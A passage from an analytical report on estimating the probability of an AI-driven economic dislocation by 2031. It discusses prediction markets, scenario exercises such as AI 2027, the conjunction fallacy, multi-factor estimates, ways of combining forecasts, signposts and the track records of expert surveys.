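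Chow and colleagues suggest borrowing as an alternative, because it pays off even if prices never adjust. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that everyone will be dead in a year. If she borrows $10 at no interest, she expects to repay only $5. Borrowing is attractive to her at any interest rate below 100%. But few lenders offer ordinary people large, long-term loans on good terms, so this belief too may have little effect on market rates.

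These objections are strongest for extinction or an AI takeover and much weaker for a dislocation as defined here, because courts, exchanges and pension funds would still exist after a 30% fall in share prices or a rise in unemployment. Choosing the direction of a trade is a harder problem, because a dislocation could send the share index up or down 30%, and the winning company might not have publicly traded shares. Someone could be confident that upheaval was coming and still not know what to buy. The absence of an obvious AI-dislocation trade is therefore some evidence against a high probability, but much less than it would be if every dislocation moved prices the same way.

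### Prediction markets

Prediction markets avoid some of this guesswork because their contracts pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. Kalshi's contract on a Citrini-style slump is the closest example, although it pays out whatever the cause.

The prices of such contracts can make rare, distant events look much more likely than traders believe they are, because correcting a price ties up money for years. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an AI dislocation occurs by the end of 2031 trades at 10 cents. A trader who thinks the true probability is 2% could buy the opposite side for 90 cents and expect to receive 98 cents, a return of about 9% over five years. Government bonds yielding 5% a year would return about 28%. Unless the exchange pays interest on the money tied up in the contract, she would need to buy the opposite side for less than 77 cents to do better than bonds. The dislocation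 contract could therefore trade as high as 23 cents without giving her a reason to correct the price.

Thin trading adds another error, because one enthusiastic buyer can move the price when few people will sell. Even on Metaculus, where forecasting costs nothing, far fewer people answer the questions closest to a dislocation. By June 2026, more than 1,900 people had forecast when general AI would arrive, according to Andrews and Farboodi. Only 344 had forecast how long superintelligence would take to follow weak AGI, and 144 had forecast when world output would first grow by more than 30% in a year. Chow and colleagues want heavily traded contracts on long-run GDP growth, which would measure expectations of economic change more directly than bonds or shares do.

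## How can scenarios be turned into probabilities?

Scenarios describe a few possible futures in detail, often without giving any probabilities, whereas a market price reduces many possible futures to a single number. To get a probability from a scenario, a forecaster has to separate the event that matters from the story around it.

### What scenarios are for

A scenario is a plausible story about the future that people use to test their plans. For example, a finance ministry that depends on payroll taxes can ask how it would pay for unemployment benefits if firms replaced many of their office workers within two years. This can expose a weakness in the ministry's plans even if nobody knows how likely the scenario is.

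The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures built from six uncertainties, including how fast AI improves, how concentrated its development is and how many jobs it displaces. Progress slows in two futures and continues in two others. In the fifth, "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, the economy grows substantially and many people lose their jobs. This future is the closest to an AI dislocation, but it might fail the test for L because the developers are still racing one another.

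For the first edition of its scenarios, in 2023, the office gave each of five uncertainties two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. It eliminated the implausible and incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. Because the five were not chosen by likelihood, it would be wrong to infer that each has a 20% chance.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, started with nine yes-or-no questions, which have 512 possible sets of answers. Two of the questions resemble links in the dislocation chain. One asks whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast, and the other whether one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors. The centre discarded the sets of answers it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest. It left out futures with powerful open-weight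 models but no large-scale misuse, not because it considered them unlikely but because it thought misuse mattered more for policy. The remaining scenarios don't cover every possibility, so their probabilities would not add up to 100%.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) has five main scenarios, each with two endings. In "The Plateau", a leading company bets on one last enormous training run. One ending is an investment bust, in which the run disappoints and AI shares plunge. In the other, the run succeeds, but a rival matches the new system four months later. Neither ending is a dislocation, because the first has no jump in capability and the second has no lasting lead.

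*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a single story with two endings, one an AI takeover and the other something close to utopia. In the story, AI fully automates coding in early 2027 and an intelligence explosion follows late that year, according to AI Futures Project's *Our first project*. The leading company is fictional, and its competitors are three to nine months behind it in late 2025. Unlike the two policy exercises, this scenario is meant to be an accurate prediction.

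Many readers took the title of AI 2027 as a forecast that AGI would arrive in 2027. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their median dates were somewhat later. A scenario set in the most likely year can be much too early on average. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 11% in 2029 and 9% in 2030, with smaller chances after that. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, and there is a 77% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2027.

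The German appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* assigns probabilities to three cases for 2026 to 2029 that differ only in the speed of AI progress. It gives a 5% chance to a plateau, 50% to progress continuing at its current pace and 45% to faster progress. The cases are meant to cover every possibility without overlapping, so their probabilities can add up to 100%.

| Scenarios | Number of futures | What separates them | Probabilities |
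|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science | 5 | Six uncertainties | None |
| Centre for Future Generations | 5, with 10 endings | Mainly speed and concentration of AI development | None |
| *AI 2027* | 1, with 2 endings | Choices made late in the story | None for the story as a whole |
| appliedAI Institute | 3 | Speed of AI progress | 5%, 50% and 45% |

The institute's 45% covers any future in which progress compounds rapidly, whether or not the best system gains three years of progress in twelve months, so it is not an estimate of P(J). The institute supports the figure with the timelines of AI company leaders and early signs that AI is speeding up AI research, but it doesn't show how this evidence leads to 45% rather than 30% or 60%. It also sets no numerical boundary between continued and accelerated pace, so two reasonable judges could disagree in 2029 about which had happened.

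### Should scenarios have probabilities?

The Government Office for Science excludes likelihoods from its report. It argues that AI involves deep uncertainty, where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and that neither more data nor calculated probabilities can resolve this uncertainty. Its scenarios also leave out any response by the British government, so that officials can test different responses against them. A probability assigned to such a scenario would therefore apply only if the government did not respond.

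The Centre for Future Generations considered adding likelihoods to its scenarios but decided against it, because it wanted readers to take each future seriously and think about the decisions leading to it. Planners who saw "3%" beside a scenario might stop reading. The centre did give numbers for conditions within the scenarios, such as the computing power used in the largest training runs, which initially grows by a factor of 2.5 a year in the slowest scenario and 3.5 in the fastest. These numbers help readers recognise which scenario the world is starting to resemble.

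Another difficulty is that publishing a forecast can change what happens. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which can speed up AI development. Some scenarios are meant to change events. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes and recommends a way the American and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario's probability depends partly on how many people it persuades.

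But planners can't avoid probabilities, because their budgets imply them. Suppose an emergency benefits system costs $10 million to prepare and would prevent $400 million of losses in an AI dislocation, but would otherwise be useless. Building it is worthwhile on average if the probability of a dislocation is above 10/400, or 2.5%. A government that understands these figures and declines to build it is acting as if the probability were lower. The Government Office for Science also expresses likelihoods in words, for instance when it expects frontier AI development to remain highly concentrated. Readers may take such wording to mean anything from 60% to 95%.

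Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools" and to spend less time debating precise probabilities. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan even if they think it unlikely, because the consequences would be so serious. Forecasts can help planners decide which AI futures deserve similar preparation and what would have to happen before those futures could occur. Sarma and colleagues also recommend conditional questions, such as how the path of AI would change under a different investment or diplomatic policy. An official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening can't tell whether any available action would make it less likely.

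This is good advice for choosing which plans to test, but it doesn't help decide how much to spend on them. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that a small chance of catastrophe can be used to justify almost any precaution. A sensible compromise is to assign probabilities to the few defined events that determine whether a plan is needed, and not to detailed stories.

### Why detailed stories seem likely

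A detailed story can seem more likely than a vague one, even though every added detail is another way for it to be wrong. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in a 1983 paper. They described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student, and asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. The second answer can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. Judging two events together as more probable than one of them alone is called the *conjunction fallacy*.

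Professional forecasters made the same mistake. At a forecasting conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The geometric mean was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The longer story was easier to believe because the invasion gave people a reason for the suspension.

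AI scenarios carry the same risk. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance of a dislocation by 2031, then reads a story in which it happens, the leader is American, China steals one of its models and Congress responds with an emergency tax. If each added detail has a 50% chance given everything before it, the full story has a probability of about 0.6%. A reader who finds the story convincing may still raise the estimate above 5%.

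Reading a scenario is sometimes a good reason to raise a probability. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that writing out a complete future makes them notice questions they had missed and realise that a possibility is more or less likely than they had thought. A reader who learns from a story that AI could automate AI research, having never considered it, should raise the probability of that general event but give the particular story a lower probability.

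Counting cases makes the conjunction fallacy easier to avoid. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 65% of participants committed it when they estimated what percentage of men had had heart attacks and what percentage were both over 55 and had had heart attacks. Only 25% did when asked how many of 100 men fell into each group. Imagining 100 futures similarly helps in forecasting a dislocation, because the futures with both a jump and a decisive lead can't outnumber those with a jump.

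### Long chains and forgotten routes

Breaking an event into steps protects against the conjunction fallacy, but it can push the estimate too low. In August 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver described six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, which made the overall chance about 2%. Trump's win doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but multiplying six probabilities makes a low answer almost inevitable. Even an 80% chance at each stage would have given only 26%.

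Forecasters who split a scenario into many steps and give each one a cautious probability can make almost anything look improbable. They may also forget that success at one step is evidence about the next. A candidate who survives five rounds of voting is probably stronger than he first looked, so a forecaster who started by giving him a 50% chance in each round should give him a higher one in the sixth. Similarly, if AI fully automates AI research by 2029, sceptics will have reason to reconsider their doubts about the later steps.

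A chain also describes only one route to an outcome, and people tend to forget the others. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this with a diagram of reasons a car might not start. People who saw the full diagram assigned 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". A second group saw the diagram without three of its branches, including the ignition and starting systems. Judging by the first group's answers, the share for "all other problems" should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14%.

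The main chain of events that could lead to an AI dislocation involves automated research. Other routes include a new method of training AI, a sudden large increase in computing power, and a new design that makes existing chips far more productive. None is very likely to cause a dislocation, but the estimate needs a separate term for their combined probability.

### An estimate with four factors

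The main route requires AI to fully automate AI research, followed by J, L and E. Write A for full automation before 2031. Then

P(dislocation by this route) = P(A) × P(J given A) × P(L given A and J) × P(E given A, J and L)

Three invented forecasters show how much the result can vary.

| Factor | Cautious | Middle | Confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: full automation before 2031 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
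| J, given A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| L, given A and J | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| E, given A, J and L | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| All four | 0.18% | 1.9% | 14.4% |

The confident forecaster accepts the AI Futures Project's short timelines. The other two give automation a probability below 50%, perhaps because so many current forecasts depend on the same few measurements. The values for J extend below and above the 27% to 40% range obtained by adjusting Forethought's model. The values for L lie within the range for one company leading all others, and should be higher if a lead by one country also counts. Raising the middle forecaster's L from 0.3 to 0.55 increases the result from 1.9% to 3.5%.

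The deadline also makes the later factors depend on when automation happens. If AI fully automates research in December 2030, the jump, the six-month lead and the economic change all have to happen during 2031. A forecaster who expects automation just before the deadline should therefore use lower values for the later factors than one who expects it in 2028.

Now add the routes without full automation. While research continues as usual, J has a probability of at most about 14% over five years. Any lead would probably be shorter than after full automation, because competitors could copy the new method, as they did with reasoning models. With the factors in the same order, plausible values are

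cautious: 0.85 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.09%

middle: 0.60 × 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.27%

confident: 0.20 × 0.15 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.30%

The first number in each line is the probability that AI does not fully automate research before 2031. The two routes can't both happen under this definition, so their probabilities can be added, giving totals of 0.27%, 2.2% and 14.7%. The extra routes increase the cautious forecaster's estimate by almost half but hardly change the confident one's. Including them therefore matters most for people who doubt that AI will automate research.

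### Which factor matters most?

Doubling any one factor doubles the result for the main route, so a factor matters more when people disagree about it more. The table starts with the middle forecaster's 1.9% and changes one factor at a time to the cautious or confident forecaster's value.

| Factor changed | With the cautious value | With the confident value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| J | 1.0% | 2.9% |
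| L | 1.3% | 3.2% |
| E | 1.4% | 2.9% |

Automation contributes most to the gap between the two forecasts. The confident forecaster's value for it is 5.3 times the cautious one's, compared with 3 times for J, 2.5 for L and 2 for E. Multiplying these ratios gives about 80, which is the full difference between 0.18% and 14.4%. On a logarithmic scale, automation accounts for 38% of the disagreement.

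No single change raises the middle estimate above 4%. A forecaster has to be confident about all four factors to reach 14.4%. Even if AI were proven to have automated research in time, the estimates would still differ widely, at 1.2%, 4.8% and 18%.

Forecasters can assess a policy in the same way. If requiring the leader to share its methods halved P(L given A and J) and left the other factors unchanged, it would also halve the probability of a dislocation by this route. But if sharing led more firms to adopt AI quickly, P(E) might rise and offset some of that reduction.

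### When the factors rise and fall together

Suppose a fourth person thinks each of the three forecasters has an equal chance of being right. Averaging their answers for each factor and multiplying the averages gives

0.45 × 0.40 × 0.33 × 0.43 = 2.6%

This is less than half the correct answer. The probability is 0.18% if the cautious forecaster is right and 14.4% if the confident one is. The average of the three results is 5.5%.

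The multiplied averages are too low because the forecaster who is confident about one factor is confident about all of them. If AI does automate research, that is evidence for the confident forecaster's view of the world. The fourth person's probability of J should then rise from 40% to 50%. If J also happens, the probability of L should be 44% instead of 33%, and if L follows, the probability of E should be 56% instead of 43%. Multiplying these updated values gives 5.5% again:

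0.45 × 0.50 × 0.44 × 0.56 = 5.5%

There are physical reasons to expect the timing of automation and the size of the jump to be connected. For example, if AI researchers need few chips, automation is likely to come earlier and the jump to be larger.

Some factors may pull in opposite directions. A company that keeps its best system in-house may be more likely to hold a decisive lead but less likely to change the economy. Suppose secrecy and open sale are equally likely. With secrecy, L has a probability of 50% and E has 20%. With open sale, L has 10% and E has 60%. Multiplying the averages gives 12% for L and E together, but the correct figure is

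(0.50 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.60) ÷ 2 = 8%

A forecaster therefore needs to imagine the world after the earlier steps have happened, then judge how likely the next step is in that world.

### Combining three forecasters

The simplest way to combine the three results for the main route is to average them:

arithmetic mean = (0.18% + 1.92% + 14.4%) ÷ 3 = 5.5%

Another method first converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), then takes their geometric mean:

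geometric mean of odds = (0.0018 × 0.0196 × 0.1682)^(1/3) = 0.0181

Odds of 0.0181 to 1 correspond to a probability of 1.8%. Including the routes without full automation would raise the two answers from 5.5% and 1.8% to 5.7% and 2.1%. The emergency benefits system that breaks even at 2.5% is worth building at 5.5% but not at 1.8%.

The arithmetic mean is appropriate if the forecasters hold rival theories and one of them is right, but nobody knows which. A one-third chance that the true probability is 14.4% then contributes 4.8 percentage points to the mean, however low the other two estimates are. However, one reckless forecaster can dominate the result. If the confident forecaster said 60%, the mean would rise to 21%.

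The geometric mean of odds is easier to defend if the forecasters are judging the same situation and their errors scatter around the truth on a scale of odds. It reflects the large difference in odds between 1% and 10%, whereas the arithmetic mean barely changes when a forecast moves from 0.01% to 1%. But one forecaster who is overconfident that the event won't happen can drag the geometric mean down. If the cautious forecaster said 0.0018% instead of 0.18%, the combined probability would fall from 1.8% to 0.4%, while the arithmetic mean would stay above 5%.

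The two methods also respond differently to new evidence. If every forecaster agrees that some evidence multiplies the odds by five, the geometric method gives 8.3% whether they update before or after combining their views. With the arithmetic mean, updating the combined 5.5% gives 22.5%, but updating each forecaster first and then averaging gives 18.5%. These results differ because the evidence also makes the confident forecaster more likely to be right. Someone using the arithmetic mean should therefore give that forecaster more than a third of the weight after the update, which brings the answer back to 22.5%.

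For an AI dislocation, much of the disagreement is about which theory is right, especially whether automated research can keep accelerating without more chips. That favours an arithmetic mean, but not necessarily with equal weights. Someone who gives the confident forecaster a 10% chance of being right, and splits the rest equally between the other two, gets an average of 2.4%. The choice of weights can matter as much as the choice of formula. Adding a second confident forecaster to the panel would change the weights without adding any evidence.

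### Updating on a signpost

A *signpost* is an early event that should change the probability of a scenario. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing long timelines if AI can complete, without help, software projects that take several weeks, or if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. They warn against letting such events trigger a policy automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests that researchers expected to remain hard for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically.

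The appliedAI Institute reviews the evidence for its probabilities within two weeks of a trigger event, and it publishes an explanation if a probability changes by more than five percentage points. One trigger is several laboratories reporting that AI writes most of their research code. The institute's own assessment already says that AI writes most of the code at Anthropic and OpenAI, but it is unclear whether this counts, because the trigger doesn't define research code. To be useful, a trigger needs a definition and a date set before anyone knows the outcome.

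The strength of a signpost depends on how much more likely it is if the scenario is coming true than if it isn't. Suppose the signpost is that, at some point before 2029, one developer stays at least nine months ahead of every rival for three months. OpenAI's lead in December 2024 was about that large but shrank too soon to count. Take 1,000 possible futures and a starting probability of 2%:

- A dislocation happens in 20 futures, and the signpost appears in half of them, or 10.
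- No dislocation happens in 980 futures, and the signpost appears in a tenth of them, or 98.

The signpost is five times as likely in a future with a dislocation. It appears in 108 futures altogether, and 10 of those contain a dislocation, so the probability rises from 2% to about 9%. The same calculation with odds is

new odds = old odds × 5 = (0.02 ÷ 0.98) × 5 = 0.102

Odds of 0.102 to 1 convert back to a probability of about 9%. Even strong evidence leaves a dislocation unlikely if its starting probability was very low. The same evidence would raise a 45% probability to 80%.

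By comparison, the 50% automation milestone is probably a weak signpost. Anthropic was already about halfway there in August 2026, by its own count, so AI may well pass 50% without causing a dislocation. If the milestone occurs in 90% of futures with a dislocation and 60% of the others, reaching it raises the probability of a dislocation only from 2% to 3%.

Several signposts can also contain the same information. Two independent signposts that each multiply the odds by five would raise the probability from 2% to 34%. But if the second is a news report about the first, the probability should stay at 9%, the result of the first signpost alone. The absence of a signpost is also evidence. If no developer has held such a lead by the end of 2028, 892 of the 1,000 futures remain possible. Only 10 of them contain a dislocation, so the probability falls to 1.1%.

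## What probabilities do forecasters give, and how good is their record?

No published survey, tournament or prediction market has included a question on the probability of an AI dislocation. Researchers have asked experts about explosive AI progress, the concentration of power and economic growth, but not about a decisive lead and its economic effects together. Most of the closest questions cover only a sudden jump in AI capability.

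### The closest published probabilities

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports how researchers who publish at leading AI venues answered three questions about an intelligence explosion. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked a small group about faster AI progress for METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025). The institute also runs a standing panel of AI experts, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). MIT researchers asked a different group about 24 kinds of AI risk, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

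| Asked by | Question | When | Who answered | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Is it broadly correct that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress over ten times as fast in under five years? | October 2023 | 299 researchers | Median 41–60% |
| AI Impacts | Will technological progress speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of machines that outperform people at every task? | October 2023 | 298 researchers | Median 20% |
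| AI Impacts | Will machines be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of that point? | October 2023 | 282 researchers | Median 10% |
| METR | Will growth in effective compute triple by 2029? | Published August 2025 | 8 experts, 10 superforecasters | Medians 20% and 8% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | What share of the panel will say at the end of 2030 that AI progress was rapid? | 2025 | Expert panel | 23% |
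| MIT | Will AI-driven centralisation of power cause a catastrophe by 2030? | Late 2025 | 272 experts | Above 10% |

The 20% for a tenfold speed-up applies only after machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. A forecast for 2027 to 2031 also needs the chance that such machines arrive in time. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report a combined forecast of 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. A straight line between those points gives 16% by 2030, so

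0.16 × 0.20 ≈ 3%

The same researchers should give J a higher probability than this. J requires AI progress to triple in speed, which is much less than a tenfold speed-up of all technology, and AI might automate its own research long before it can do every other job.

The two-year medians of 20% and 10% were the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although AI improved enormously over those years. Individual answers varied widely. In 2016, the middle half ranged from 5% to 50% for the tenfold speed-up and from 1% to 25% for vastly superhuman AI, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017).

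METR's question is closest to J, because making three years of progress in 12 months means tripling the pace. But its deadline falls two years before J's, and 18 people are too few to represent any profession.

The institute's 23% is a forecast of the share of panelists who would choose "rapid progress" as the best description, but AIgazine reported it as the probability of rapid progress. A panelist who is certain that 23% will choose "rapid" would answer 23%, despite seeing no chance that a majority will choose it. Another who sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid" might give the same answer. The institute revised its report after readers pointed out the problem, according to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

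The MIT question about centralised power is the closest anyone has come to asking about a decisive lead. But its definition of catastrophe is broad enough to include losses of more than $100 billion, about a third of 1% of US annual output, as well as more than a million deaths. Power could also become centralised without any capability jump, for instance if a government used existing AI to watch its citizens.

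Some surveys cover several links separately. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI-driven research and about technology companies' valuations and hiring. In its economic study with Karger and colleagues, the institute asked about growth under rapid progress, but not about who would control the AI. Readers can't simply multiply such answers, because they aren't conditional on all the earlier links.

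Metaculus has questions on when weaker and stronger forms of general AI will arrive. In late July 2026 the median dates were August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the stronger form. It is tempting to conclude that forecasters expect a gap of four years, but the difference between two medians can be very different from the median gap. Take three equally likely futures:

| | Weaker AI | Stronger AI | Gap |
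|---|---|---|---|
| Future A | 2027 | 2032 | 5 years |
| Future B | 2028 | 2029 | 1 year |
| Future C | 2033 | 2034 | 1 year |

The median dates are 2028 and 2032, but the gap is one year in two of the three futures. Sarma and colleagues note that some tests for the stronger form include robotics, so part of the gap may also reflect progress in robots.

In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that less than a year will separate AI that can do 90% of knowledge jobs from AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, and a 50% chance that the gap will be less than four years. He expects the economy to move more slowly, with only a 25% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge jobs within three years of being able to do 90% of them. E allows two years, although jobs and share prices could change abruptly long before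 AI did half of all knowledge work.

### How earlier AI forecasts turned out

The largest test of AI forecasts against outcomes comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the questions had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table, based on the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, gives the probabilities they had assigned to what happened.

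| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Forecasters missed by even more in an earlier contest. In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict the best MATH score by June 2022. They expected 12.7%, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). The best model scored about 50%. Most forecasters were too low again in the follow-up contest for 2023, but Steinhardt did well. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, slightly below his median, and the MMLU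 result fell at the 66th, slightly above it.

More recent forecasts may have the same fault. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. Most of the panel's forecasts are far more cautious than the claims of AI company leaders. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that panelists gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

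Kokotajlo and colleagues erred in the other direction with *AI 2027*. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress on the measurable ones had run at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At 65% of the pace, full automation of coding would take three years from the scenario's publication instead of two, and would arrive in early 2028 instead of early 2027.

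That grade covers a single year, so applying it as a permanent discount would be a mistake. Lifland and colleagues reported that the group's dates have since moved earlier again.

Participants in the 2022 tournament were also too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 320,000 tonnes from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts.

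These errors need different corrections. Forecasters who called a test score above 20% extremely unlikely should have spread their probability over more outcomes. *AI 2027* set too tight a schedule. The climate forecasters expected new industrial equipment to become cheap and common too quickly. The benchmark record is a reason not to dismiss J, though the climate record is reason to doubt that factories and offices will change within E's two years. But these records cover only a handful of questions, and a surprising score on one test is much less than three years of general progress in 12 months.

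Errors about pace matter most when the forecast date is close to the deadline. If progress from the end of 2026 ran at 65% of the expected pace, a forecast that AI will automate its own research by mid-2028 would slip to spring 2029, which still leaves time for the rest of the chain. A forecast of automation at the end of 2029 would slip to mid-2031, which leaves almost none.

The tournament also compared people with two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts did no better than either rule. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still didn't clearly beat the trend rule. These results support using trend lines for ordinary years, but they don't help with J, because a rule that always extends the trend will miss every jump.

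### Why a good record is weak evidence about rare events

A forecaster can be excellent on ordinary questions and still misjudge rare events by a factor of five. Suppose that ten of a tournament's 200 questions are about events with a true probability of 5%, and she gives each of them 1%. There is a 60% chance that none of the ten events happens (0.95¹⁰), in which case her mistake *improves* her score. On average, the mistake adds only (0.05 − 0.01)² = 0.0016 to her Brier score on each of the ten questions, or 0.00008 to her tournament average, which is too small to distinguish from luck on the other 190 questions.

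The only direct test of forecasters' small probabilities is a large set of questions about rare events. The logarithmic score makes it easy to work out how many questions are needed. A forecaster's score on each question is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. If two forecasters start out equally credible, exponentiating the difference between their total scores gives the odds that one is right rather than the other.

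Suppose one forecaster answers 5% to every question, another answers 1%, and the true rate is 5%. The first forecaster's average advantage per question is

0.05 × ln(0.05 ÷ 0.01) + 0.95 × ln(0.95 ÷ 0.99) = 0.0805 − 0.0392 = 0.0413

Odds of 20 to 1 require a total advantage of ln(20), or about 3.00. The number of independent questions needed is therefore

3.00 ÷ 0.0413 ≈ 73

If the true rate is 5%, even 73 questions will favour the 5% forecaster by at least 20 to 1 only about half the time. On average, 3.65 of the events will happen. Four events would favour her by 36 to 1, but three would favour her by only 7 to 1. There is also a 2% chance that none happens, which would wrongly favour the 1% forecaster by 20 to 1. If the true rate were 1%, it would take about 121 questions to favour the 1% forecaster by 20 to 1.

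The question of whether a dislocation happens by the end of 2031 will resolve only once. If one happens, the result will favour the 5% forecaster over the 1% forecaster by 5 to 1. If none happens, it will favour the 1% forecaster by only 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or 1.04 to 1. Repeating the question for 73 consecutive five-year periods would take 365 years. An uneventful five years would do little to settle even a much wider disagreement. The cautious and confident forecasters invented earlier gave totals of 0.27% and 14.7%, and such a period would favour the cautious one by only 1.17 to 1.

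The questions must also be independent, which is hard to arrange in AI. For each of the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament, we can divide the experts' probability by the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. But all four outcomes depended heavily on how fast language models would improve, so together they provide little more evidence than one of them would alone. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

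In the tournament, forecasters who were accurate in the short run did not agree about long-run risks, so there was no shared view for others to adopt. The correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about catastrophes by 2100 were all close to zero.

### How the question changes the answer

AI Impacts asks half its respondents for the chance that a milestone will arrive within a given number of years, and the other half for the year by which that chance will reach a given level. In 2023, the first group put a 50% chance of machines that can do every task 34 years away, while the second put it 17 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. The tests for J, L and E use a fixed deadline, the format that has consistently produced later dates.

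Changing the event's description can matter even more. In AI Impacts' next survey, in December 2024, the median date was 2042 for machines that can do every *task* and 2098 for machines that can do every *occupation*, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). One would expect the two dates to be close, since occupations are made up of tasks.

Estimates of small probabilities are the most sensitive to how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Those who first saw the odds of some familiar unlikely events gave much lower answers. The difference between formats was nearly six orders of magnitude, slightly less than the gap between 5% and one in 20 million. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less easily swayed, but a format effect one-hundredth as large in logarithmic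 terms would still change an answer by 15%, and an effect one-sixth as large would turn 2% into 0.2%.

Careless answers also push small averages upward, because nobody can answer below zero. If 95 people give an event 0.1% and five who misread the question say 20%, the average is 1.1%, or 11 times what most of them believe. The median would stay at 0.1%. For a rare event, a survey should report both the average and the median, and let people answer in odds such as "1 in 500". A slider marked in whole percentages forces anyone who thinks the probability is 0.2% to choose between zero and 1%.

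### Who answers, and what they have to gain

The response rate to AI Impacts' survey was only 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. The 2024 survey had 1,580 answers after the researchers removed people they had invited by mistake. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies, who have the best view of automated research, were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

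*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, in which academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading AI companies. The company researchers may know more, or people who expect explosive growth may be more likely to join such companies. The interviews can't distinguish between these explanations.

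Inside knowledge can also mislead. In a 2025 METR trial described by Sarma and colleagues, experienced programmers were 19% slower when they used AI tools, but believed that the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have since improved, but the trial is a reason not to treat researchers' impressions of a speed-up as measurements.

Experts can disagree widely even about what AI can do now. In a small survey from October 2026, 26.2% of the 103 researchers who answered the news site Cybernews said AI that can help build better versions of itself with little human involvement already exists. Another 21.4% expected it within two years, and 35% thought it would take between three and 25 years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Respondents probably interpreted the question differently, with some picturing a coding assistant and others a laboratory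 without people.

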